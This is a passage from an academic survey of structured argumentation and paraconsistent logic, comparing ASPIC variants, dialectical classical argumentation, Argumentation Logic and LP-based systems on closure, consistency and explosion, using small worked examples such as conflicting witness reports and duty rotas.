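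ASPIC⊖ also lacks undercutting attacks, so it cannot represent Olga's reports of faulty airbags or the witnesses' admission that they are unreliable. D would still defeat C if someone added undercutting, but the published proofs do not cover that case.

The results are also limited to grounded semantics. Let a stand for "Ann is on the night shift" and b for "Ben is on the night shift", and suppose there are equally strong presumptions for a, for b and for ¬(a ∧ b). Call the arguments A, B and R, and let X be the argument A, B → a ∧ b. X attacks R, but R can attack X in return, because a rebuttal may now target the conclusion of a strict rule. A and B can likewise attack the arguments against them. Under Dung's preferred semantics, one extension therefore contains A, B and R but not X, which R attacks, so closure fails. Amgoud and Besnard found this problem with symmetric attacks. Grounded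 semantics avoids it only by accepting none of A, B and R.

### Joint support

The graph for this rota shows that R attacks X, but it does not show that anyone who accepts A and B must accept X. Cramer and Bhadra had earlier proposed adding that information to the graph. Cramer and Friese combine this idea with the attacks of ASPIC⊖ in a new system, Deductive ASPIC⊖. Its graphs have a second relation, joint support, between a set of arguments and a single argument. The set {A, B} supports X because a strict rule leads from the conclusions of A and B to the conclusion of X.

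The semantics labels each argument IN (accepted), OUT (rejected) or UNDEC (undecided). As in Dung's theory, an argument is OUT if an IN argument attacks it. But an argument may also be OUT because of what it supports. Suppose A and B jointly support X through a strict step, and R attacks X. If R is IN, X is OUT. If A is also IN, B must be OUT.

Cramer and Friese compare this to contraposition, which lets us infer that b is false when a is true and a ∧ b is false. Contraposition is a property of the strict rules in ASPIC+, and in the new system it is also part of how the labels spread.

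Several conditions govern this backward movement:

- An argument never loses its place because of a weaker one. B is rejected in this way only if A is at least as strong as B. If B is stronger, the labelling has to keep B and give up A.
- Indecision travels back too. If X is UNDEC and A, which is no weaker than B, is IN, then B cannot be IN.
- Rejection has to start with an attack. Every claim entails itself, so strict rules can produce an endless chain of arguments, each supporting the next. Without this condition, a labelling could reject the whole chain, justifying each rejection by the next one, even though nothing attacked any of the arguments. Cramer and Friese therefore require a finite chain of supports that ends in an argument attacked by an IN argument.

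A labelling is admissible if every IN argument meets the conditions for acceptance, the OUT arguments are exactly those that meet the conditions for rejection, and every argument without defeasible rules is IN. An admissible labelling is preferred if no other admissible labelling accepts all of its IN arguments and more. Cramer and Friese prove that every graph of this kind, even one with infinitely many arguments, has at least one preferred labelling. If the graph contains no supports, the preferred labellings match Dung's preferred extensions.

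The following table applies this semantics to both versions of the coffee example, assuming all the presumptions are equally strong. The original example has two preferred labellings.

| Argument | Original example, first labelling | Original example, second labelling | Both witnesses call themselves unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| J (sugar) | IN | OUT | UNDEC |
| M (no sugar) | OUT | IN | UNDEC |
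| C (no rain, by explosion) | OUT | OUT | OUT |
| F (rain) | IN | IN | IN |

The last column differs from the result under ordinary preferred semantics, where the forecast was not accepted. John's and Mary's remarks about themselves still prevent the system from accepting J or M. But the system can label C OUT without deciding which witness is right, because D attacks C and D is IN in every labelling.

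#### What the proofs establish

Cramer and Friese prove that, under their preferred semantics, Deductive ASPIC⊖ satisfies all five postulates: closure, direct consistency, indirect consistency, non-interference and crash-resistance. They believe it is the first system in the ASPIC family to do this under a semantics that allows several extensions while also allowing preferences, undercutting and attacks on strict conclusions.

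Closure follows almost directly from the treatment of support. If every argument in a supporting set is IN, the supported argument must be IN too, because otherwise the weakest member of the set would fail the conditions for acceptance. For direct consistency, suppose two accepted arguments have contradictory conclusions. At least one uses a defeasible rule, because the system's axioms must be consistent. If only one does, the other defeats it. If both do, they attack each other, and at least one attack succeeds because two arguments cannot each be weaker than the other. Indirect consistency follows from these two results, and no step in the proof uses explosion.

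Non-interference is much harder to prove. The proof compares an argument in the merged system with a reduced version that omits all axioms and defeasible rules about the other subject. In any preferred labelling, if the reduced version meets the conditions for rejection, so does the original, and if the original meets the conditions for acceptance, so does the reduced version. The proof can therefore replace mixed arguments with arguments about a single subject, much as Borg and Straßer do by trimming premises.

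These results depend on several assumptions about the logic. The negation of a sentence must be true exactly when the sentence is not, and a conjunction must be true exactly when both its parts are. Any two satisfiable sets of sentences without shared atoms must be satisfiable together, and no atom may be true under every interpretation or false under every interpretation. Propositional and first-order classical logic meet these assumptions, but LP does not, because it allows a sentence and its negation to be true together. The theorem therefore applies to systems that keep classical logic, although the proofs of closure and direct consistency suggest that part of the method might work with other logics.

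Deductive ASPIC⊖ also makes restrictive assumptions about preferences. It requires a total order of the defeasible rules, with ties allowed, and ranks arguments by their weakest rule. The proofs don't cover systems that use the last-link principle, which caused the trouble in ASPIC Lite, or systems in which some rules cannot be compared.

#### An error in the earlier system

Cramer and Bhadra's system, Deductive ASPIC−, already had joint support. It added auxiliary arguments to translate each graph with supports into an ordinary Dung graph, so that any of Dung's semantics could be used. Cramer and Bhadra claimed that this guaranteed closure and both kinds of consistency. Cramer and Friese report that the proof of one lemma overlooked strict rules without antecedents, and that closure can fail when such rules are present.

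A rule with no premises, such as → ¬(q ∧ ¬q), always applies, so closure requires the reasoner to accept its conclusion. Passing rejection back to the supporting arguments cannot preserve closure here, because the supporting set is empty. The new system distinguishes an argument supported by the empty set from an argument without any support. It also forbids attacks on arguments that consist only of strict rules, and labels all such arguments IN.

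Cramer and Friese also define a grounded semantics for their system and prove that each graph the system generates has exactly one grounded labelling. They say that closure and consistency also hold under this semantics, but leave non-interference and crash-resistance to future work. The best results for preferences and generalised rebuttal are therefore split between ASPIC⊖, which covers grounded semantics without undercutting, and Deductive ASPIC⊖, which covers preferred semantics with undercutting.

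### Committing to premises and supposing them

All these systems assume a reasoner who can find every relevant classical argument, which is unrealistic in practice. Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025) point out in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* that deciding whether a conclusion follows is probably intractable even in propositional logic and is undecidable in first-order logic. Standard systems of classical argumentation also check that each argument's premises are consistent and that none is superfluous, which requires more computation.

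These checks also have little in common with real debate, where people normally hear an argument first and then point out any conflict among its premises. Van Berkel and colleagues compare this to how Socrates led people to see that they had contradicted themselves. D'Agostino and Modgil built a system around this practice in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic*. Later papers call the system dialectical classical argumentation.

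The system has no defeasible rules, so the statements of the two witnesses and the forecaster become uncertain premises: q, ¬q and s. Each argument divides its premises into two groups. It commits to some, which means that it puts them forward as true, and it supposes others for the sake of argument because an opponent has committed to them. Write (Σ, Γ, φ) for an argument with commitments Σ, suppositions Γ and conclusion φ, and write ⊥ for an absurdity, a sentence that is always false. The dispute then goes as follows:

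1. ({s}, ∅, s) is the forecast. It commits to s and supposes nothing.
2. ({q, ¬q}, ∅, ¬s) commits to both witnesses' statements and uses explosion to attack the forecast.
3. (∅, {q, ¬q}, ⊥) replies to the explosive argument. It supposes the two statements to which that argument commits, derives an absurdity from them and so defeats it.

Attacks can target only commitments, and the reply has none, so nothing can defeat it. The grounded extension therefore contains both the reply and the forecast. The system only had to be able to produce the reply, without checking the explosive argument for consistency.

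#### The rules of defeat

Whether an argument y defeats an argument x depends on the set E of arguments that the reasoner is considering for acceptance. If the conclusion of y is an ordinary claim, y defeats x only if that claim contradicts a premise β to which x commits, y is not weaker than β, and everything y supposes is a commitment of x or of a member of E. If the conclusion of y is ⊥, at least one of y's suppositions must be a commitment of x, so that x contributes to the contradiction.

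When an argument for a contradiction (⊥) has no commitments, its attacks succeed regardless of preferences. If preferences could block them, a reasoner might rank each premise in an inconsistent set so highly that no attack on the set succeeded. Van Berkel and colleagues consider it incoherent to prefer committing to inconsistent premises.

A reasoner who replies to y with a member of E may suppose only y's commitments. Otherwise the reasoner could refute opponents by supposing claims they never made.

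Suppositions are useful even when no argument uses explosion. Van Berkel and colleagues describe a university with a travel budget of £2,000, which is too little for both conference A and conference B. Attending both would also rule out conference C, because of the dates. A and B have equal priority, C has less, and the budget is fixed. Since nobody can attend both A and B, the clash of dates shouldn't stop anyone from attending C.

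Under grounded semantics, standard classical argumentation fails to reach this conclusion. The argument against C has attending A and attending B among its commitments. One can reply that the budget rules out B if someone attends A, but attending A then becomes a commitment of the reply. A matching argument has attending B as a commitment and concludes that nobody attends A. The two arguments defeat each other, so neither can defend C. In the dialectical system, attending A is only a supposition of the reply, because the opponent has already committed to it. The reply's only commitments concern the budget, which has the highest priority, so nothing defeats it. The grounded extension then supports attending C without choosing between A and B.

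#### Reasoning with limited resources

Suppose a reasoner accepts that the coffee contains sugar (q), that it is sweet if it contains sugar (q → t), and that it is not sweet (¬t). The reasoner can derive t from q and q → t but has no time to work out the arguments for ¬q and for ¬(q → t). If ¬t has a higher priority than the argument for t, the attack on ¬t fails. In a standard system, an extension can then contain all three premises, although they are inconsistent. The usual proof of consistency assumes that the reasoner has all three counterarguments.

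The dialectical system requires less of the reasoner, who already has arguments for t and for ¬t and only has to combine their premises into an argument for ⊥. When this argument merely supposes all three premises, it defeats any argument that commits to one of them, as long as the set under consideration commits to the other two. An admissible set therefore cannot contain all three premises.

Van Berkel and colleagues specify what the reasoner must be able to construct. In the following conditions, Δ and Γ are sets of premises.

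- For each claim α in the stock, the reasoner has the argument from α to itself.
- If the reasoner has an argument for α from Δ and one for its negation from Γ, it also has an argument for ⊥ from Δ and Γ together.
- If the reasoner has an argument for α from Δ and Γ together, and Δ shares no vocabulary with Γ or α, it also has an argument for ⊥ from Δ or an argument for α from Γ alone.

The third condition supplies the reply in the coffee example. The explosive argument derives ¬s from q and ¬q, which share no vocabulary with ¬s. Without q and ¬q, no premises remain, and ¬s cannot be derived without premises, so the reasoner must have an argument for ⊥ from q and ¬q. Applying the condition takes relatively little computation, because an algorithm can find such separate groups of premises in quadratic time. Applied to a finite set of arguments, the three conditions add only finitely many more.

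Belnap worried that a computer might draw an answer from a contradiction that nobody had noticed. A dialectical reasoner may also accept an extension whose premises contain a contradiction it has not discovered. But the third condition gives some protection. A contradiction can stay hidden only until the reasoner uses it to attack a claim on an unrelated subject, because the reasoner then has the means to show that the attacking argument's premises are absurd.

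Non-interference also requires that adding an irrelevant premise not make an argument stronger under the preference ordering. Suppose s has a higher priority than ¬s, and r is irrelevant to both. If the argument from ¬s and r to ¬s were stronger than the argument from ¬s alone, it might defeat s. D'Agostino and Modgil can prevent this either with a proof method that never adds irrelevant premises or with an ordering under which they do not strengthen an argument. One common ordering ranks an argument below another if one of its premises ranks below all of the other's. This ordering meets the requirement because adding premises cannot remove the weak one.

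#### How much the system accepts

The dialectical system's conclusions are closely related to those of preferred subtheories, Gerhard Brewka's method for reasoning from ranked claims. To build a subtheory, one takes a maximal consistent subset of the highest-ranked claims, adds as many claims from the next rank as consistency allows, and continues down the ranks. The conference example has two preferred subtheories, one with A and C and the other with B and C.

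Van Berkel and colleagues prove that a conclusion follows from at least one preferred subtheory exactly when some preferred extension supports it. Whether a subtheory is consistent, and what follows from it, depend on the inferences that the reasoner can make. Earlier work had established this match for stable extensions. The new result is more practical because a reasoner can show that an argument belongs to a preferred extension by answering its attackers one by one, while showing that it belongs to a stable extension requires accounting for every argument in the graph.

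Each conclusion of the grounded extension follows from every preferred subtheory, but van Berkel and colleagues give a counterexample to the converse. Still, the dialectical system yields more conclusions under grounded semantics than standard classical argumentation does, including the one about conference C.

Suppositions make acceptance harder to compute. In Dung's theory, an argument has the same attackers whatever else the reasoner accepts. In the dialectical system, accepting more arguments adds commitments that opponents may suppose, so an argument can gain defeaters as the extension grows. The usual step-by-step construction of the grounded extension must therefore be modified. The proof system in *A Nonmonotonic Proof Theory for Dialectical Argumentation Under Bounded Resources* (van Berkel and Modgil, 2024) handles this by building and evaluating arguments in turn. It marks each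 argument as introduced, accepted or rejected, and the reasoner can look for counterarguments when needed instead of constructing every argument in advance. Van Berkel and Modgil prove that the system derives exactly the grounded conclusions.

Prakken's main objection to classical argumentation is that a system with only deductive rules cannot naturally model some common kinds of defeasible reasoning. This objection also applies to the basic dialectical system. For instance, when Olga denies that an airbag makes a car safe, she has no defeasible rule to undercut, so she would have to treat Paul's rule as an ordinary conditional and attack it as a premise. Van Berkel and colleagues report that the distinction between commitments and suppositions has since been adopted for ASPIC+ arguments, which can use defeasible rules.

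The dialectical method does not depend on explosion either. Van Berkel and Modgil extend it to any monotonic logic that meets three conditions. Every claim must entail itself, a claim and its contradictory must together entail ⊥, and unrelated premises may contribute to a conclusion only if they are absurd in themselves and the logic is explosive. If the logic is not explosive, the third condition becomes Borg and Straßer's Pre-Relevance.

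## The case that argumentation already does the work of a contradiction-tolerant logic

In the dialectical system, classical logic still yields an argument from the two witnesses' statements to "it will not rain", yet the system accepts the forecast. Some theorists conclude from such results that no special base logic is needed. They treat the whole system as a function from a set of claims to the conclusions it accepts, so S |~ φ means that the system accepts φ given the claims in S. If p is John's statement that the coffee contains sugar, ¬p is Mary's denial and r is the forecast, then {p, ¬p, r} |~ r, but not {p, ¬p, r} |~ ¬r. The contradiction therefore does not lead the system to accept everything. This makes |~ paraconsistent by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, although every argument inside the system uses classical logic.

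### Extensions as maximal consistent subsets

For some systems it is possible to say exactly what this consequence relation is. Take sequent arguments with classical logic and two attack rules. One is direct defeat, which targets a single premise. The other, consistency undercut, lets a logical truth such as ¬(p ∧ ¬p) attack any argument whose premises include both p and ¬p, and likewise for every other inconsistent set of premises. Under preferred or stable semantics, each extension then consists of all the arguments that use premises from one maximal consistent subset of the stock, and every such subset gives an extension. The proof is short:

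1. Let T be a maximal consistent subset. No argument from T attacks another, because the attack would show that T is inconsistent.
2. Suppose an argument uses a premise γ from outside T. Adding γ to T creates a contradiction, so T entails ¬γ, and some argument from T attacks the one that uses γ. The arguments from T therefore attack all the others, which makes them a stable extension.
3. Now start from any preferred extension and collect the premises of its arguments. An attack on one of these premises is an attack on a member of the extension, so the extension answers it. The extension therefore defends, and contains, every argument with consistent premises from this collection.
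4. If the collection were inconsistent, it would have a smallest inconsistent part, in which all the members but one entail the negation of the remaining one. The extension would contain that argument and attack itself. (A premise that contradicts itself never gets in, because a logical truth attacks it and nothing attacks a logical truth.)
5. The collection is therefore consistent and lies inside some maximal consistent subset. By steps 1 and 2, the arguments from that subset form an extension. A preferred extension cannot be part of a larger one, so the two are the same.

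Arieli gives an example with the uncertain claims x, ¬x ∧ y and y ∧ z (here relettered) and a fixed rule that y ∧ z implies w. It has two stable extensions, one built from x and y ∧ z and the other from ¬x ∧ y and y ∧ z, each with the fixed rule, and both support w. Arieli also reports that if a system has the consistency undercut rule and lets nothing attack logical truths, deleting every argument with inconsistent premises leaves its complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions unchanged. A designer can thus leave the explosive arguments in such a system without changing any conclusion.

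The match with maximal consistent subsets depends on the attack rules, though. In the rota example, the entries are p, q and ¬p ∨ ¬q. If ordinary undercut is the only rule, each entry refutes the other two as a pair but neither of them alone. The arguments that use a single entry then defeat every argument that combines entries, and together they form a stable extension. Its conclusions include all three entries, which are jointly inconsistent. To get the match, a designer has to let arguments attack single premises.

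The connection between argument systems and consistent subsets is older than Dung's graphs. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, restates in current terms a system he published in 1992. It starts with an argument for each premise and combines arguments by modus ponens. When it derives a contradiction, it finds the least reliable premise involved and adds an argument against that premise from the others. Suppose there are three reports, in increasing order of reliability: the ferry is running, neither the ferry nor the train is running, and the train is running. The second report counts against the first, but the third counts against the second, so the system restores the report that the ferry is running. When two premises cannot be compared for reliability, the system considers every way of ranking them. Roos proves that the resulting theorems are the claims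 that follow from every most reliable consistent set of premises.

### Three ways to read off conclusions

A stock with several maximal consistent subsets has several extensions, so a reasoner still has to choose how to draw conclusions from them. Each policy for extensions matches a policy for subsets:

- Some extension contains an argument for φ exactly when some maximal consistent subset entails φ.
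- Every extension contains an argument for φ, perhaps a different one each time, exactly when every maximal consistent subset entails φ.
- All the extensions share an argument for φ exactly when φ follows from the claims that all the subsets share. The grounded extension gives the same conclusions.

Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, call these possible, plausible and surest answers. In their example, a university's records list Victor as the teacher of a graduate course, which would make him a full professor and therefore a researcher. They also list him as a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers or lecturers. A proponent claims that Victor is a researcher, and an opponent replies that he is a teaching assistant. The proponent answers that Victor also teaches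 the undergraduate course, so he is a lecturer and not an assistant. The opponent has no further reply, but could have defended the opposite claim just as well from the assistantship record, so "Victor is a researcher" is only a possible answer. "The graduate course is a graduate course" is among the surest answers, since no conflict involves that record.

A small stock shows how the readings differ. Suppose that, according to one report, Ann and Ben attended a meeting (a ∧ b), and according to another, Ben did not attend but Carla did (¬b ∧ c). In classical logic the two reports cannot both be true, so the stock {a ∧ b, ¬b ∧ c} has two maximal consistent subsets, each containing one report. In LP both reports can hold, provided that a and c are each at least true and b is both true and false.

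| Conclusion | Some extension | Every extension | Shared argument | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (Ann attended) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| c (Carla attended) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| a ∨ c | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| a ∧ c | No | No | No | Yes |
| b (Ben attended) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ¬b | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| b ∧ ¬b | No | No | No | Yes |
| An unrelated claim | No | No | No | No |

The shared-argument reading leaves only logical truths, because the two subsets have no claim in common. Requiring support in every extension yields slightly more: Ann or Carla attended, Ann attended if Ben did, and Carla attended if he did not. Accepting whatever at least one extension supports yields the conclusion that Ann attended and the conclusion that Carla attended, but not their conjunction. LP keeps the undisputed parts of both reports and confines the contradiction to whether Ben attended.

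Most people who read the two reports would probably conclude that Ann and Carla were both there, which favours LP. But Qiao and Roos, in *An argumentation system for reasoning with LPm*, point out that methods based on maximal consistent subsets treat each claim as an independent source of information that may be wrong. A report that is wrong about Ben may describe a different meeting, in which case it is no evidence about Ann either. The classical method suits cases like this, where one error discredits the whole report. If an error should discredit only one detail, LP is suitable, but a designer can also keep classical logic and split the reports into a, b, ¬b and c. All three readings then accept a and c. LP doesn't need the reports to be split, because in LP a conjunction holds exactly when its parts do.

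### Proofs that withdraw their conclusions

An extension is a finished set of arguments, and says nothing about how a reasoner might reach it step by step. In 2022, Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer, in *Annotated Sequent Calculi for Paraconsistent Reasoning and Their Relations to Logical Argumentation*, gave a method of proof that can take back what it has already derived. Every sequent in the proof has one of three marks. The mark [i] means that the proof has introduced the sequent and provisionally accepts it, [e] means that an attacker has eliminated it, and [!] means that it is finally accepted. With defeat as the attack rule and classical logic as the base, the coffee example goes as follows:

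1. r ⇒ r [i]. The forecast starts out as provisionally accepted.
2. p, ¬p ⇒ ¬r [i]. Explosion provides an argument against it.
3. ⇒ p ∨ ¬p [!]. This logical truth has no premises, so nothing can attack it.
4. p, ¬p ⇒ ¬r [e]. The logical truth eliminates the explosive argument, because p ∨ ¬p entails ¬(p ∧ ¬p).
5. r ⇒ r [!]. The forecast is now final.

The last step is allowed only if the proof contains every attacker that can be derived from the available premises, and a finally accepted sequent attacks each one. Here the only other set of premises that yields an attacker is {p, ¬p, r}, and the same logical truth attacks that attacker too.

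The witnesses' own statements never become final. When p ⇒ p eliminates ¬p ⇒ ¬p, a special rule lets the eliminated sequent attack p ⇒ p in turn, provided that this attack would reinstate it. Then p ⇒ p is the eliminated sequent, and applying the rule again reverses the result. Each intermediate state corresponds to one of the two stable extensions.

New premises can also overturn final verdicts. Arieli and colleagues use a base logic in which p does not entail ¬¬p, and start with the premises {p, ¬p, ¬¬p, ¬¬¬p}. Each claim after the first attacks only the one before it, so nothing attacks ¬¬¬p. The calculus therefore accepts ¬¬¬p and ¬p. Adding ¬¬¬¬p gives ¬¬¬p an attacker, and the calculus then accepts p, ¬¬p and ¬¬¬¬p instead.

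For a fixed stock, however, a finally accepted sequent stays accepted. If the stock is consistent, the calculus gives the same conclusions as its base logic. If a proof applies the rule for final acceptance wherever it can, the finally accepted sequents, marked [!], form the grounded extension of the sequents derived so far. The provisional and final sequents together form a stable extension if the proof is coherent, which roughly means that no attacker loses its own status during its attack. An odd cycle of attacks allows no coherent proof, just as it may allow no stable extension.

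Arieli and colleagues prove that the calculus does not explode if its base logic is paraconsistent or obeys contraposition. Contraposition was part of the problem in ASPIC+, but here it helps prevent explosion. If p and ¬p lead to absurdity, contraposition lets us derive ¬(p ∧ ¬p) without premises, and this result defeats the explosive argument.

### Reductio as self-defeat

All these systems start with a logic and add attacks, whereas Argumentation Logic reconstructs classical logic from attack and defence. In *On Argumentation Logic and Propositional Logic*, Kakas, Mancarella and Toni (2018) keep only the direct rules of classical proof, which join and split conjunctions, remove double negations and derive a contradiction from a claim and its negation. They leave out reductio ad absurdum, the rule for inferring ¬φ when supposing φ leads to a contradiction.

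Let T be a fixed theory. An argument is a set of sentences that someone proposes to add to T.

- A set A attacks a nonempty set Δ if T, A and Δ together yield a contradiction by the direct rules.
- To defend against A, a reasoner can adopt the opposite of one sentence in A. If A contradicts T by the direct rules, T is a sufficient defence by itself.
- Δ is acceptable if every attack on it has a defence that is itself acceptable once we have adopted Δ. An attack that comes from Δ itself, or from the defences adopted so far, has no answer.

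The theory entails φ if φ is acceptable and its opposite is not. Kakas and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice. You plan to travel to Africa, you should not travel there without a hepatitis B vaccination, and you should avoid steroids if you have the vaccination. The proposal to have the vaccination attacks the supposition that you do not avoid steroids. The only defence is to go without the vaccination, but your travel plans rule that out, and nothing can attack the plans because they belong to T. So the supposition is not acceptable, while avoiding steroids is.

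The same exchange is a proof by reductio. We suppose that you do not avoid steroids, show by a smaller reductio that you need the vaccination, and reach a contradiction. In Argumentation Logic, the failed supposition counts as self-defeating because it either contradicts the theory directly or relies on defences that cannot be accepted together with it.

This interpretation requires each supposition in a proof to be necessary for the contradiction that refutes it, a condition Kakas and colleagues call the genuine absurdity property. Proofs by explosion typically break this condition. To derive γ from inconsistent premises, we suppose ¬γ, derive a contradiction from the premises without using ¬γ, and then reject ¬γ because of it. Kakas and colleagues prove that, if T is consistent, every classical theorem has a proof that meets the condition, and Argumentation Logic entails exactly what classical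 propositional logic does. Their proof covers a language with only "not" and "and", which are enough to define the other connectives.

#### What happens when the theory is inconsistent

Suppose the premises of a theory T are that Ann attended, that Carla attended, that Ann and Ben did not both attend, and that Carla did not attend without Ben. These premises are inconsistent, so every sentence follows from them in classical logic. Argumentation Logic still entails that Ann and Carla attended, and more generally it entails whatever follows from T by the direct rules. It entails neither that Ben attended nor that he did not, because both suppositions contradict the theory. *AL+* (Kakas and Mancarella, 2024) compares such cases to logical paradoxes, in which rejecting a sentence does not make its negation acceptable.

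A less obvious contradiction causes more trouble. Let T contain ¬(¬x ∧ y), ¬(¬x ∧ ¬y), ¬(x ∧ z) and ¬(x ∧ ¬z). The first two premises rule out ¬x whether or not y is true, and the last two rule out x whether or not z is true. Kakas and colleagues show that, for any unrelated claim d, neither d nor ¬d is now acceptable. The attack on d consists of x and ¬(x ∧ d). A defender has to adopt either ¬x or x ∧ d, but T makes both self-defeating. The logic rejects almost everything that the premises do not directly yield, whereas classical logic would accept everything.

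This can prevent a reasoner from drawing useful conclusions. If we add to T that it will rain (r) and that it will not rain without the match being called off, ¬(r ∧ ¬s), a sensible reasoner would conclude that the match is off (s). But x and ¬(x ∧ s) attack s in the same way, and s has no acceptable defence. The hidden contradiction about x therefore blocks the inference from rain to the match being off, which is the kind of interference the coffee example was meant to expose.

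#### Ignoring self-defeating attacks

Kakas and Mancarella address this problem in *On the Extension of Argumentation Logic* with an extended logic, AL+, which lets a reasoner ignore any attack that is not acceptable in the original logic. In the simplest case, argument *a* attacks both itself and *b*, and nothing else attacks *b*. Dung's preferred semantics accepts neither argument, because *a* attacks itself and nothing defends *b*. AL+ accepts *b* because its only attacker defeats itself.

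In the weather example, every attack on s is self-defeating, so s becomes acceptable. The opposite of s still contradicts T directly, so AL+ entails that the match is off. The unrelated claims d and ¬d also both become acceptable, so a reasoner may adopt either one, although the theory entails neither. This is to be expected, since T contains no information about d. Kakas and Mancarella prove that AL+ leaves the conclusions from consistent theories unchanged. In *AL+* (2026), they describe the idea as a generalisation of reductio, in which an argument can defeat itself by conflicting with something it needs for its own defence.

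Neither version yet covers the simplest contradictions, in which one database entry negates another, although these are the most common in practice. Both assume that the direct rules derive no contradiction from T, which excludes {p, ¬p, r} and the two reports about the meeting. Kakas and colleagues suggest working with the directly consistent parts of such a theory, and Kakas and Mancarella suggest letting conflicting premises defend themselves against each other, but neither idea has been developed yet.

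Kakas, in *Argumentation* (2025), makes the broader claim that argumentation can be the basis of all reasoning, with strict logical reasoning as a special case at its boundary. The equivalence with propositional logic supports this for consistent theories. It gives weaker support to the claim that argumentation removes the need for logical rules, because the direct rules still determine which arguments attack which others.

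### Computing a tolerant logic with arguments

Qiao and Roos also use argumentation to compute the conclusions of a paraconsistent logic, minimally inconsistent LP. They represent each conclusion as an argument that may rest on assumptions that particular claims are not contradictory. Adaptive logics work similarly. *Relations between assumption-based approaches in nonmonotonic logic and formal argumentation* explains that an adaptive logic can infer A whenever its core logic yields "A or something abnormal", by assuming that the abnormality is absent.

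Qiao and Roos find the assumptions with a tableau, a tree of the ways the premises could hold while the conclusion fails. Suppose the premises are that Ann is not on duty and that Ann or Ben is. If "Ben is on duty" does not hold, "Ann is on duty" must, which makes the claim about Ann both true and false. LP allows this, so the tableau does not close. It closes if we assume that the claim about Ann is not contradictory, and that assumption becomes the basis of an argument that Ben is on duty.

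If we add two premises, that the laboratory is open if Ben is on duty and that it is not open, the four premises become inconsistent. At least one of the claims about Ann, Ben and the laboratory must then be contradictory. For each claim, there is an argument that it is contradictory, which assumes that the other two are not. These three arguments attack each other, and the argument that the claim about Ann is contradictory also attacks the argument that Ben is on duty. In one of the three stable extensions, the claim about Ann is contradictory, so it no longer follows that Ben is on duty.

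Another contradiction can restore the argument that Ben is on duty. If someone reports that the laboratory is open after all, the claim about the laboratory is contradictory without any assumptions. That contradiction explains the whole conflict and leaves no reason to doubt the claim about Ann. The only remaining stable extension therefore includes the argument about Ben.

Qiao and Roos prove that minimally inconsistent LP entails a conclusion exactly when every stable extension contains an argument for it. This partly supports the view that argumentation can replace a contradiction-tolerant logic. Argumentation reproduces the part of the logic that withdraws conclusions, but the tableaux follow LP's rules, so the base logic is still paraconsistent. This base logic allows too few inferences and defeasible assumptions add the missing ones, whereas in the classical systems the base logic allows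 too many and attacks remove the bad ones.

### Deriving a logic from principles about attack

Corsi (2021), in *Argumentation Theory and Alternative Semantics for Non-Classical Logics*, asks which logic follows from plausible principles about attack. In her semi-abstract frameworks, each argument has a claim but no premises or internal structure. Some principles are easy to justify. For example, an argument that attacks "it is rainy today" should also attack "it is rainy and cold today", because the longer claim entails the shorter one.

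Classical logic also requires the converse principle, that any argument attacking a conjunction attacks at least one of its parts. The rota is a counterexample, because the claim that Ann or Ben is off attacks "Ann and Ben are both on the night shift" without attacking either half. For negation, classical logic requires any argument that does not attack a claim to attack the claim's negation. An argument about the weather would then have to attack either "the coffee contains sugar" or "the coffee contains no sugar".

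This last principle, about negation, is closely connected to explosion. Suppose a conclusion follows from some premises if every argument that attacks the conclusion also attacks at least one of the premises. Then ¬r follows from the separate premises p and ¬p only if every argument that attacks ¬r also attacks p or ¬p. The principle guarantees this. Without it, there can be an argument for r that attacks neither premise, and explosion fails.

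To separate the plausible principles from the others, Corsi takes "X attacks A" to mean that, from some viewpoint, A is false whenever X is true. The principles that this reading supports characterise a logic called LM, which lacks three rules of Gentzen's sequent calculus for classical logic, one each for "not", "and" and "if". So a theorist who takes attack as basic has some reason to accept a logic weaker than classical logic. This counts somewhat against the view that argumentation lets everyone keep classical logic. But Corsi's frameworks cover only claims, and a classical logician can reply that the rota refutes the principle about conjunction only because the frameworks leave out joint attacks on several claims.

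### An answer or a concession?

An advocate of paraconsistent logic could say that defenders of this third view concede the main point, since they agree that a reasoner with contradictory information needs a consequence relation that does not explode, and they provide one. The remaining dispute is whether the tolerance should be in the individual inferences or in the procedure that selects among arguments. Defenders of the view can accept this and still claim an advantage because, unlike LP, their relation keeps every classical conclusion from consistent premises.

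This answer suits someone who only wants sensible conclusions from a contradictory database, but not someone who wants a base logic, because the resulting relations do not meet the usual definition of one. The relation that requires support in every extension is not monotonic, since p follows from {p} but not from {p, ¬p}. The relation that requires support in at least one extension is monotonic, and Grooters and Prakken try it as a source of strict rules in ASPIC+, but it fails Cut and so is not transitive.

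The tolerance also depends on attack rules designed for the purpose, which rely on the base logic, and argumentation alone does not provide it. Dung's definitions do not prevent the two witnesses from blocking the forecast under grounded semantics in ASPIC+, or the rota's three entries from appearing in one extension when undercut is the only attack. Arieli notes that consistency undercut has no effect in Kleene's three-valued logic, which has no logical truths to serve as attackers. It has no effect in LP either, where no set of premises is contradictory enough to be a target. In the classical systems, the law of non-contradiction keeps explosion under control by serving as an argument that nothing can attack.

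This control also requires computation. Before the annotated calculus finally accepts the forecast, it has to derive every argument against it, and each separate contradiction in the database produces at least one. The dialectical system also has to refute these arguments, though it can wait until they arise. A program with a paraconsistent base logic never builds them, so it doesn't have to refute them.

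## Whether the accepted conclusions stay consistent when the logic is weakened

A program with a paraconsistent base logic never builds the arguments that rely on explosion. But attacks are arguments too, and a program with a weak logic may be unable to build one against a mistaken premise. It then accepts that premise, perhaps along with others that contradict it. Grooters (2014) tested for this in *Paraconsistent Logics in Argumentation Systems* by taking the strict rules of ASPIC+ from several paraconsistent logics and checking the closure and consistency postulates. LP and one of da Costa's systems failed. Two papers by Grooters and Prakken explain the failures and develop a repair.

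### Priest's counterexample

The counterexample for LP came from Priest himself. It has four premises, which we can read as entries in a rota:

- Ann is on duty (a).
- Ann is off or Ben is on (¬a ∨ b).
- Ann is off or Carla is on (¬a ∨ c).
- Ben is off or Carla is off (¬b ∨ ¬c).

All four entries are uncertain and equally strong, and there are no defeasible rules. In classical logic, the first three entries imply that Ben and Carla are both on duty, which contradicts the fourth. Any three entries likewise contradict the remaining one, so each preferred extension leaves out one entry.

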